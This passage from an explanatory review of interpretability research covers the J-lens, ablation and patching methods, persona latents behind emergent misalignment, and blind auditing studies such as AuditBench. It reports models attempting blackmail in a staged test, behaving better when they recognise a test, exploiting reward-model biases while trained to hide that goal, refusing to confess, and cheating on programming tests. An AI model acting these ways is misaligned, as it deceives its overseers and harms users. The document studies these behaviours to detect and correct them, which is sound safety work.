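| The rest | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part made up only 6–7% of the variance in the first test and about 10–15% in the second. The remainder lost most of its effect when the researchers stopped it from changing the J-space. The "spider" swap also took effect earlier in the network than a swap of the answers, so it didn't work merely by inserting the number 6.

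A model can use the same direction to answer different kinds of question. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries but in none for numbers at normal strength. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

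The model can also change the contents of its J-space when instructed. When it was told to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, the J-lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". A concept was less prominent when the model was told to ignore it than when it was told to focus on it. Telling the model "don't think about" a concept left the concept about as prominent as simply mentioning it would have.

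### Most processing lies outside it

The team then removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every token, over a range of layers. The strongest version of this ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero. Summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. But the model could still classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage about as well as before. It also did much better on maths problems when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly.

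Much of what a model does needs no concept that the J-lens can name. An unexplained module is likely to be in this part of the model's processing, where the lens is least useful. When Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to SAE latents, at most about 15% in any layer gave a sharply peaked list of tokens without just promoting the next word. Many of the others handled syntax and bookkeeping. One tracked the loop variable in a countdown loop, and another tracked the first digit of a page range in a citation. Their J-lens lists were unrelated to these functions, so an investigator would have to go back to reading passages of text.

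When the model calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in that order. Swapping these values changed the answer as expected, but swapping 4 or 17 had almost no effect. The first addition therefore seems to happen outside the J-space, with only its result appearing there.

The 10% figure is a share of variance, and the swaps show that a component with a small share can matter a great deal. The figure therefore doesn't mean that 90% of the computation can't be put into words. Some of the remainder may also consist of concepts that need more than one token. The lists are mostly noise in the first third of the network, and the researchers can't tell whether this part has no content that can be put into words or the lens fails to find it.

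### Auditing with the J-lens

The J-lens takes little compute, which makes it attractive for checking what a model may be computing without writing it down. In the staged test with the email assistant, the lens gave "leverage" and fragments related to "blackmail" as Sonnet 4.5 read about the affair, and "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. When the team removed the directions for 28 such words about tests and fiction, the share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. Recognising the test was therefore one cause of the model's good behaviour, though the model still did not attempt blackmail in most runs after the directions were removed.

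The team also examined a model with a hidden objective of exploiting biases in reward models, much like the model with 52 biases discussed earlier. "Reward" or "bias" appeared in the J-lens lists even on unrelated questions, such as 17 times 23. Neither word appeared for a control model, or when the team used the logit lens. These words point towards the hidden objective, but the researchers already knew the objective when they chose which words to count.

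A test with an automated investigator is less hand-picked. Given six transcripts and 18 claims about what the model was representing, an agent with J-lens lists did about as well as one with NLA descriptions on four transcripts and worse on the other two. It missed, for example, the claim that the model represented a user as Russian before there was any obvious clue.

The right answers in that test came from earlier NLA work, and Neel Nanda wasn't confident enough in NLAs to trust those answers. In a forum comment responding to this doubt, Viswanath describes inserting a known concept into the activations and checking whether the NLA names it. The NLA named concepts both inside and outside the J-space, with no false positives in four kinds of control. The model itself named only those inside. If this also holds for natural activations, NLAs could cover some of what the J-lens misses.

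### Before and after post-training

Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens to compare a base model with the assistant that Anthropic trained from it. They gave both models a message from a user who had taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and whose pain had gone. Partway through the message, the words the J-lens listed for the assistant included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING", while those for the base model included "pain", "now" and "feels". When the message gave a normal dose, the assistant's list included "safe" instead.

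The two models gave similar replies in these experiments, so researchers who compared only the replies could have missed the difference. The same pattern appeared when users mentioned a bereavement or a hazard at work, although each set had only nine or ten prompts. Unlike a base model, an assistant doesn't have to predict the user's next words, so it may be able to use the positions in the user's message to prepare a reply.

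The assistant and the base model also differed when told not to think about something. The concept usually appeared in both models' lists, but words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of trials for the assistant and 17% for the base model, and "damn" appeared in 82% and 30%. The researchers tentatively interpret this as the assistant registering its own failure, but acknowledge that the words may be a response to the instruction instead.

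Researchers can also use the J-space to change a model's behaviour through training. The team interrupted Haiku 4.5 during tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections that drew on ethical principles. On later tasks without interruptions, its dishonesty score in reports about fabricated software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for ethical words raised the score to 0.22. The reflections the model had learned to give were evidently affecting its behaviour even when it was not asked to reflect.

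### How surprising is this structure?

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, an account of the brain in which information becomes conscious when a shared system broadcasts it to many specialised ones. Gurnee and colleagues draw an analogy about function and take no position on subjective experience. They also list differences from the brain, including the network's lack of recurrent loops within a single pass. Bergmann (2026) notes in *What Anthropic’s J-space research means for the future of AI* that many readers nevertheless took Anthropic to be claiming that its models are conscious.

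The neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects to the analogy itself. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* (2026), he argues that a workspace theory reduced to what a system can report is scientifically trivial. According to the newsletter *Anthropic’s global workvibes theory*, he also complains that the paper keeps few requirements beyond those that naturally come with reportability, that the logit lens already captures much of the structure, and that the team drew the boundaries between layers after seeing the results.

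Training would plausibly produce something of this kind anyway. A language model acts only by producing tokens, and training rewards correct predictions in a vast range of contexts. If the model represents "France" in a common format that it can use to name the country's capital, language and currency, it doesn't have to learn each connection separately. Gurnee and colleagues make similar arguments, and suggest that a format close to the vocabulary is convenient because every computation must eventually lead to words.

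That would make the structure less mysterious, but it wouldn't make the measurements wrong. The lens selects directions for their effect on words, so some of the results about reports follow from that selection. But the selection doesn't guarantee that "spider" will feed into a calculation about legs, or that sentiment classification will still work without the J-space. The team also has some evidence for the lower boundary that doesn't depend on the lens. When they gave the model a blend of two country names, activations in early layers followed the proportions of the blend. From around layer 38, the activations usually settled close to one country or the other.

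In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda (2026) also thinks that the J-space picks out something significant, whether or not it resembles a global workspace, and that the hypothesis led to useful predictions. But he warns that it's easy to read too much into analysis done after the fact.

### Information that is present but not used

Between 2016 and 2019, researchers trained classifiers that recovered syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length from networks' activations. Barez and colleagues caution that finding information in a network supports only limited conclusions, since later layers may not use it.

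The J-space experiments show that a representation can be readable as plain words and still have no noticeable effect on a particular task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens lists whatever the task. They then swapped the representation of "Spanish" for that of "French". When asked to name the language, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it switched its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so it must have been using some other representation of the language for that task.

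The model can also use information that doesn't appear in the J-lens lists. When it continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines in roughly the right place, which requires keeping track of their length. But no numbers appeared in the lists, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

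A readable word may not describe the input either. When the model was told to imagine that some JavaScript was Python, "python" moved much higher in its J-lens list. But the output of a classifier for real Python code, which used only the rest of the activation, barely changed.

Whether the model uses a representation can depend on how the question is phrased. The team gave it sentences that implied France without naming it, then removed the "France" direction from the early part of the J-space. The model could still name the country about as well as before. But when they asked it to name a country that the sentence did *not* describe, it wrongly answered "France" about five times as often as before. Someone who tried only the first question would have concluded that the model didn't use the direction.

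## How is a guess about a region's function tested?

Examining a module gives researchers only a guess about its function. To test the guess, they change the module while the model runs and check whether the model's output changes as predicted. They can remove the module's contribution, replace it with its value from another prompt, or shift it in a chosen direction.

### What replaces a removed module?

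Later layers always receive some number from a module, so a researcher who ablates it has to choose that number. Suppose a head writes 4, 5 or 6 into one entry of the residual stream, equally often, depending on the input:

| Ablation | What later layers receive | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The whole contribution, including the part that never changes |
| Mean | 5 | The variation between inputs |
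| Resampled | The value from another, randomly chosen input | The link between this input and the value |

The head never writes less than 4, so setting its output to 0 gives the later layers a value they have never received. If one of their neurons fires whenever the entry falls below 3, zeroing the head switches on a neuron that is normally silent. The output may then get worse even if the head is irrelevant to the task. This is one reason to be careful with results such as the damage from zeroing massive activations, since setting them to their average values does much less damage.

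*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) favours mean and resampled ablation because they keep the model closer to its usual activations. Both methods also preserve whatever is constant across the reference texts, such as generic grammar processing, so a researcher can isolate one task. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) tried both zero and mean ablation while cutting a model down to the parts needed for one task. The reduced model needed more parts to perform well with zero ablation than with mean ablation.

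Replacing a head's output with its mean can also give the model a value that no input produces, such as 0 for a head that writes −1 and +1 equally often. Resampling uses an output the head produced on another input, but this can insert wrong information as well as remove the right information. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead uses a constant chosen by optimisation to do as little damage as possible. Any remaining damage is then more likely to come from the missing information than from a poor substitute.

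### Copying an activation from one prompt to another

Activation patching is a more targeted form of replacement. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with two prompts:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and save one module's activation.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it would normally complete with "Rome", but replace that module's activation with the saved one.

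If the model now answers "Paris", the module carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. That information could be the city, or the landmark's identity, which later layers use to look up the city. Patching the same module in a question about the landmarks' ages would help tell these apart, because the city alone shouldn't change that answer.

A patch often moves the answer only part of the way, so researchers measure

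recovery = (patched score − original score) / (source score − original score)

Suppose the score is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". If it is −4 on the Colosseum prompt, +4 on the Eiffel Tower prompt and +2 after patching, then patching recovers 6 of the 8 points between the two prompts, or 75%. Barez and colleagues warn that this measure can be below 0% or above 100%, and that it is hard to interpret when the two prompts start with nearly equal scores.

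A successful patch shows that the module can change the answer while the rest of the model runs normally. Showing that a module or circuit is necessary or sufficient requires further tests, such as those used on neuron communities. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

Causal scrubbing tests a more detailed hypothesis. If a head tracks only whether the subject is plural, then replacing its activation on "The parents" with its activation on "The dogs" shouldn't affect the choice between "is" and "are". If the choice changes, the hypothesis is incomplete.

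### What a successful push shows

To steer with an SAE latent, researchers add α*v* to the activation, usually at every token, where *v* is the latent's dictionary direction and α is the strength. If a positive α makes a model rude, later layers evidently respond to *v*. But the model may never produce such a large component along *v* on its own, and its ordinary rudeness may come from another direction. Steering also disturbs any features that overlap with *v*. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) says steering can feel like a "blunt instrument", with answers that are sometimes incoherent or end abruptly.

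A second test is to subtract *v* from a model that is already rude. If the rudeness disappears, the model probably depended on *v*. By contrast, suppressing Llama's American exceptionalism feature had no notable effect. Subtracting a random direction of the same length controls for general disruption to the model. Passing all these tests would show only that *v* influences the model's behaviour, not what makes *v* active or how later layers turn it into words.

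### Other parts can hide the damage

An ablation can also make an important module look useless, because later parts of the network that are normally inactive can take over from it. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues on this backup behaviour.

Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit for the right answer. When researchers ablate it, a backup head that normally adds nothing contributes 2.5, so the logit falls by only 0.5, far less than the first head normally contributes. If they held the backup head at its original activation, the logit would fall by the full 3. Simple redundancy can hide a module's role even if no other part changes, as with the six neurons for "an", so researchers also need to ablate modules in groups.

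### The interpretability illusion

Conversely, patching can make an irrelevant direction look important. Researchers can patch a single direction in a module's activation and leave the rest unchanged. They often find this direction by training it to have the desired effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching such a direction can produce that effect by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

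Their simplest example is a network that returns its input. It turns an input *x* into three hidden numbers, (*x*, 0, *x*), and computes

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

Only the third number contributes to the output, because the first has no effect on it and the second is zero for every input. The hidden numbers are (3, 0, 3) for the input 3 and (1, 0, 1) for the input 1. Patching from the input 3 to the input 1 along the diagonal between the first two directions produces (2, 1, 1). The output is then 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, the same as for the input 3. The patch transfers the difference between the inputs from the first number, which doesn't affect the output, to the second, which is normally inactive.

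The team found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. One prompt introduces Mary and John, then describes John handing over some milk and stops just before the recipient's name. The model correctly predicts "Mary", the name that appears only once. Earlier work had traced how attention heads pass along the position of the repeated name, and had found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless trained a direction in that MLP to carry the position. They patched between prompts with the names in opposite orders and measured how far the right name's lead over the wrong one fell:

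| What they patched | Fall in the right name's lead |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% |
| That direction without the part the MLP's output matrix ignores | 13.5% |
| Only the ignored part | 0% |

The trained direction had a large effect even though patching the whole MLP slightly increased the lead. Removing the ignored part, which has no effect by itself, eliminated most of the direction's effect. Many such combinations are possible because the MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, keeping most of its effect when the team removed its disconnected part.

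Wu and colleagues disputed this interpretation in 2024, as Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) recount in *Whose Effect Is It?* One difficulty is deciding which route is real. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in their toy network, because rotating its hidden numbers can make the suspicious direction take the role of the genuine one. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix different components. The MLP might also contain two real signals that normally cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because it would have to happen in almost every MLP between two communicating parts.

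Tanyel and Ayvaz offer a more general explanation for why patching one direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole state. If researchers split a state into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of patching each part add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole. If patching the whole moves a score by 1 and patching one part moves it by 3, patching the rest must move it by about −2. Training that rewards a larger effect favours the part with the effect of 3, whether or not that part represents the concept more cleanly.

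In one small Qwen model, a trained direction in the final state moved the answer 3.0 times as far as patching the entire state. Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, so that the direction was trained to match the effect of actually changing the input. Across the 14 models they tested, this removed most of the excess over patching the entire final state. Researchers should therefore report the effect of patching the whole module alongside that of any trained direction. But an excess doesn't prove that a direction is spurious. The residual-stream direction that passed Makelov and colleagues' check also had a larger effect than patching the whole stream, at 140.7% against 123.6%.

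### Finding the place is not explaining the behaviour

Some researchers edit facts by making a rank-one change to a weight matrix, for example so that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A successful edit doesn't necessarily mean that the matrix stored the fact. Makelov and colleagues cite a finding by Hase and colleagues that such edits can work in layers that don't seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues also show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one edit, so the edit may create a new pathway to the desired answer. Other work they cite found that editing a fact often fails to change the answers to logically related questions.

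Finding the right location gives only a partial explanation. The Colosseum patch could identify the module through which "Paris" reaches the output without showing how the model retrieved that answer.

### A checklist for claims about modules

Barez and colleagues propose judging interpretability claims on five dimensions:

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do importance scores match the effects of real interventions? | Correlation between scores and measured effects |
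| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts account for? | Share of prompts on which ablating them has a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Agreement across random seeds and paraphrased prompts |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | The three scores below |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Improvement in people's predictions of what the model will do |

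For causal validity they define

necessity = 1 − (performance without the parts / normal performance)

sufficiency = performance with only the parts / normal performance

specificity = effect on the target behaviour / total effect on the target and control behaviours

Suppose a model closes brackets correctly 90% of the time. Removing a certain circuit lowers its accuracy by 72 percentage points, to 18%, so necessity is 72 / 90, or 0.8. With only that circuit, the model scores 63%, so sufficiency is 63 / 90, or 0.7. If removing the circuit also lowers accuracy by 8 points on each of two control tasks, specificity is 72 / (72 + 8 + 8), or about 0.82. Adding more unrelated tasks would barely change the specificity score, so it means little unless the controls include tasks that the circuit might plausibly affect.

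Barez and colleagues also recommend comparing the results with those for random parts of the same size. They acknowledge that the thresholds for success may be arbitrary and that testing all five dimensions is expensive, especially when it involves people.

### A case from start to finish: emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Presenting the same code as material for a security course largely prevented this, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), so the code can't be the whole explanation.

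In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside the model. They first reproduced the effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions and answers per subject. Bad advice in any one subject made the model broadly misaligned, while correct advice did not. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting first.

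The team measured misalignment on 44 prompts like this one, with another language model as the judge. They then used an SAE trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model to search for the latents responsible. They chose the base model because they suspected the relevant concepts had formed before any fine-tuning.

| Stage of the search | Latents remaining |
|---|---|
| The whole SAE | 2.1 million |
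| Largest average rise in activation on the 44 prompts | 1,000 |
| Most misalignment when steered at a fixed strength | 40 |
| Most misalignment with at most 10% incoherent answers | 10 |

The team ranked the latents by how much their activation had risen, averaged over nine misaligned models. The latent that controlled misalignment most strongly ranked 10th, and the other nine finalists ranked from 31st to 573rd. The size of the rise therefore helped narrow the search but was a poor guide to which latents mattered most.

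### Reading and steering the latents

In ordinary documents, latent 10 was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, including wartime pilots joking about the people they had attacked. The logit lens linked it to words such as "killing" and "executions". In chats, it was especially active on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) that told the model to play a character without rules. Its peak activation distinguished these from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other kinds of jailbreak with an AUROC of 0.93. The team named it the "toxic persona" latent. Most of the other shortlisted latents were related to sarcasm or fiction.

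Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o made it answer like a comically evil character. When offered one wish, it asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives. OpenAI reports that subtracting the direction from the misaligned models almost completely suppressed misalignment in the one trained on insecure code, but worked less well in the one trained on bad legal advice.

The shortlisted latents had different effects. Steering with the toxic persona latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm latents produced factual errors. Different training sets also activated different combinations of latents. A single "evil" direction would therefore be too simple an explanation.

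Another experiment suggested why training strengthens the toxic persona latent. The team added the latent's direction to the original model, without further training, and measured the loss on each set of advice. The loss fell on every set of bad advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice. Fine-tuning on bad advice can therefore reduce the loss by making the latent more active. If the latent represents a character who behaves badly in many situations, the model may learn the character's other bad behaviour along with the bad advice.

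### The latent as a warning sign

The change in the toxic persona latent's activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison. The activation also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment became visible at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. In another test, GPT-4o learned to cheat on programming tasks. It still scored zero for misalignment on the 44 prompts, but the latent was more active, and the model had become more deceptive in other tests.

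Some models trained on text written by people gave answers that the judge called misaligned, even though the latent was not very active. These models were often incoherent too, so the team suspects a different process was at work.

The search also began with prompts known to bring out the bad behaviour. When the team ranked latents using only the training data, the toxic persona came 58th and the three main sarcasm latents came between 45th and 73rd. An investigator could reasonably read that far down the list. However, two of the ten finalists fell outside the top 1,000, and the steering tests still relied on a known behaviour.

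### Follow-ups and replications

OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the latents whose activation had fallen. The largest fall was in one that is most active at the start of the assistant's replies. Restoring it brought misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models. Testing in both directions showed that many of the latents that best restored good behaviour caused only limited misalignment when the researcher suppressed them in the original model.

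Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the approach on four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights. Fine-tuning on bad advice made 17–35% of the models' answers misaligned. The researchers read descriptions of the latents that had changed most and chose 126 as candidates. Steering with 25 of these made the aligned models give misaligned answers, and the strongest raised the rate to 62%.

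As a control, they steered three of the models with random latents from the same pool of latents with large changes. The highest misalignment rate with at most 10% of answers incoherent averaged 0.06–0.20% for random latents and 2.2–4.6% for the chosen ones. The descriptions therefore helped identify latents with the expected effect, although most candidates still failed.

The size of a latent's change again didn't predict the effect of steering with it. A latent's ability to cause misalignment also didn't predict whether suppressing it would help. In two of the models, subtracting the strongest latent didn't restore good behaviour across subjects, so anyone using steering to find a remedy would need to test the remedy itself.

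### Blocking the persona during training

Nadaf tested the idea in a different way, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed identical answers twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once as cautious. The differences between the activations gave a small set of persona directions. Nadaf fixed these in advance, then removed or added them:

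| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| Persona directions removed throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Random directions removed throughout fine-tuning | 27.5% |
| Persona directions added to the original model, at the strongest dose within the planned range | 45.4% |

This is strong evidence that the directions matter, but the intervention isn't very specific. Removing the directions during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour it was supposed to learn. The random directions are an imperfect control because they may have carried much less of the model's normal activity.

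Removing the persona directions after fine-tuning eliminated only about 36% of the misalignment. The rest may come through other routes, or the later removal may be a weaker intervention. Editing the weights afterwards also failed. In one edited model, about 97% of the persona representation had re-formed in the space the edit was meant to clear.

### How far does the explanation go?

On the four levels, the toxic persona latent is tested but not traced. Its activation rose in training, it has a plausible description, and steering it in either direction had the expected effect. Its role was stable across many training sets. On the checklist, the evidence for completeness is weaker, because subtracting the latent left some misalignment in place. Wang and colleagues say that they have a limited understanding of how the latents produce particular behaviours, and that further progress may require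 studying circuits.

Because those steps are missing, other explanations remain possible. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep personas distinct and consistent, rather than just shifting the assistant towards a harmful one. It suggests testing this by repeating the harmful fine-tuning while training the model to preserve its original questionnaire answers for a range of personas. If the assistant still becomes malicious while the other personas remain intact, the shift can happen without that damage.

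## Do these methods uncover hidden behaviour when auditors do not know what to look for?

When OpenAI's researchers searched for the latents behind emergent misalignment, they already had prompts that brought out the bad behaviour. An alignment audit, an investigation of a model for hidden or unintended behaviour or goals, often has to start without such prompts. To test how well auditors do without them, researchers implant a behaviour in a model and give the model to people or AI agents who don't know what the behaviour is.

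### The 2025 auditing game

For the game in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a red team secretly trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Like the Llama model with 52 hidden biases described earlier, it was first trained on documents saying that reward models make 52 mistakes, such as favouring any recipe that contains chocolate. The red team then trained the model to exploit 47 of these mistakes, and it went on to exploit others that this training had left out. The mistakes have nothing in common except that the model believed reward models made them, so it had apparently learned a general goal of doing whatever it thought reward models liked. Finally, the red team trained it never to admit this goal.

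Four other teams investigated the model with varying access. Most importantly, three could examine a representative sample of the training data and one could not. After a period of open investigation, the red team showed each team one of the 52 habits and asked for its root cause and any other bad behaviour with the same cause.

All three teams with training data gave the correct answer, and the team without it failed. The successful teams found the small set of documents about reward models, and could then read the list of mistakes or ask the model about them. They had also noticed odd behaviour in other ways. The model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, and when an auditor began its answer with the opening of a private note about what not to mention, it sometimes went on to mention reward models.

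The fastest success took one researcher 90 minutes with an SAE. The team gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active latents. One was most active on training documents about reward models' mistakes.

Anthropic later found a simpler explanation for what had first looked like a way to extract knowledge that the model was hiding. The team's sentence and the documents are both about AI systems with unintended behaviour. An ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, found the same documents equally well using that sentence.

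The SAE did better when the researchers started from a symptom, such as the model's strange habit of adding chocolate to an omelette recipe. Semantic search of the training data with one of these recipes returned other recipes and did not reveal the cause. But the SAE latents active while the model wrote such a recipe included some for reward-model mistakes as well as for cooking. Switching these latents on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate.

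Four teams and one model are too few to compare methods, and Anthropic says the work doesn't establish whether interpretability helps audits in practice. A real model's faults also may not come from one small set of documents. The result does show how much access to training data can help, which matters because outside auditors may not have it.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B so that others could study it. Asking the original model to continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person revealed something about reward-model mistakes in 11.4% of samples, but the rate was close to zero in the rebuilt model.

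The team then examined the 20 SAE latents that were most active at the start of the model's replies. One was active wherever the model exploited a mistake, for example when it added a country's population in brackets, used unnecessary decimal places or recommended a film. In the original Llama, the same latent was active mostly on chemistry and other technical text, and sometimes on text about machine learning. An auditor relying on a description based on ordinary text would probably have overlooked it. The researchers didn't run a new game, so they don't know whether this latent would have helped anyone find the goal.

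### AuditBench

A game with human teams is slow, and people cannot replay it once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56 models, which the SVD rank truncation study later used. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, inventing citations about AI safety or becoming steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation.

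The team trained four models for each behaviour, varying the training in two ways. Half the models learned their behaviour from 40,000 documents describing it, and half from transcripts of conversations demonstrating it. The team then trained all the models not to confess. For half of each group, it used only examples of unrevealing answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). For the other half, it also used confessions as examples of what to avoid, with a method called KTO. After KTO, the models confessed on only about 1–2% of test prompts.

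The investigating agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model. In 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The team ran each configuration 16 times on every model.

Seven of the extra tools work only through prompts. Prefilling lets the agent write the beginning of the model's answer. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own. Text completion makes it continue plain text without chat formatting. Each of these three also has a "scaffolded" version, in which a helper model writes many varied inputs, runs them and returns the results. The seventh tool provides transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor that acts out test scenarios with the model.

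The other five tools use the model's internals: SAE latents, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations in plain language.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate across all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
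| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The averages hide large differences between models. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and then with SFT, but in only 22.2% on models trained on transcripts and then with KTO. Internal tools helped only on the easiest group:

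| Behaviour learned from | Training against confession | Average effect of the internal tools, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Transcripts | SFT | Less than 1 point either way |
| Documents | KTO | Down 3.5 points |
| Transcripts | KTO | Down 3.8 points |

The best prompting tool, scaffolded text completion, also did worse on models trained on transcripts. It succeeded on 86.6% and 82.6% of runs in the two groups of models trained on documents. Given its overall rate of 58.0%, it must have averaged only about 31% on models trained on transcripts. On the hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

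Internal tools did make a clear difference in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. Using chat alone, the agent discovered this in one of 16 runs. It succeeded in eight runs with SAE latents, which pointed to AI governance and regulation. With activation oracles it succeeded in 14, and with scaffolded prefilling in 15.

No internal tool helped with the model that gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, but scaffolded user sampling worked in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned the behaviour. When asked to write user messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies.

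### Good evidence that doesn't help the agent

Before running the agent, Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether each tool's output contained information about the hidden behaviour. Tools that passed this test often failed to improve the agent's success rate. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and found three causes.

When the agent had text completion without scaffolding, it never tried the tool in two-thirds of runs. When it had prefilling, it often began the model's answer with words the model would probably have chosen anyway.

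Tools could also distract the agent. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. When given Petri transcripts, the agent asked roughly a third as many questions of its own, and in half of these runs it tested ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. The transcripts helped it find a model that deferred to users even when they were wrong (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone). But it found the model that cared strongly about animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone.

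Turning a clue into the right hypothesis was often the hardest step. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE provided a very good clue, the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. It had the same difficulty with evidence from prompts. Petri's summaries plainly described one model's rising enthusiasm, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

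A better agent might close much of this gap. Haiku 4.5 is a small model by the standards of late 2026, and the researchers expect that scaffolding may matter less as agents improve. The gap is still a good reason to distrust claims about an auditing tool that are based only on what a knowledgeable researcher can see in its output.

### Why did prompting win?

The most successful tools take the model out of its usual role as an assistant. Training against confession mostly covered conversations in which the model spoke as an assistant, so the model may not have learned to hide its behaviour when writing as a user or continuing a document. Models that learned about their behaviour from documents are especially likely to reveal it when asked to continue plain text, because the task resembles their training. A model whose behaviour came from ordinary training may not have been trained on any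 documents about it.

Other studies also suggest that audits by prompting depend on how readily a model describes its own behaviour. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), the rate at which models stated their implanted bias correlated at 0.79 with how often an auditor found the bias through prompts alone. *Pando* (2026) controls this factor by using models that explain their behaviour faithfully, misleadingly or not at all. Prompting did at least as well as every internal method when the explanations were faithful. When they were missing or misleading, gradient-based attribution, which measures how sensitive an output is to small changes in what produced it, stood out among the internal methods.

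AuditBench doesn't establish whether internal tools are worse in general, because none of its 13 configurations compared the altered model with the original Llama. SVD rank truncation later made that comparison, with good results on the models trained on documents.

The benchmark is also easier than a real audit. The agent was told that each model had an implanted behaviour, and it was allowed ten guesses. Because every model had an implanted behaviour, the success rates don't measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in a normal model.

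### Testing for a behaviour by trying to teach it

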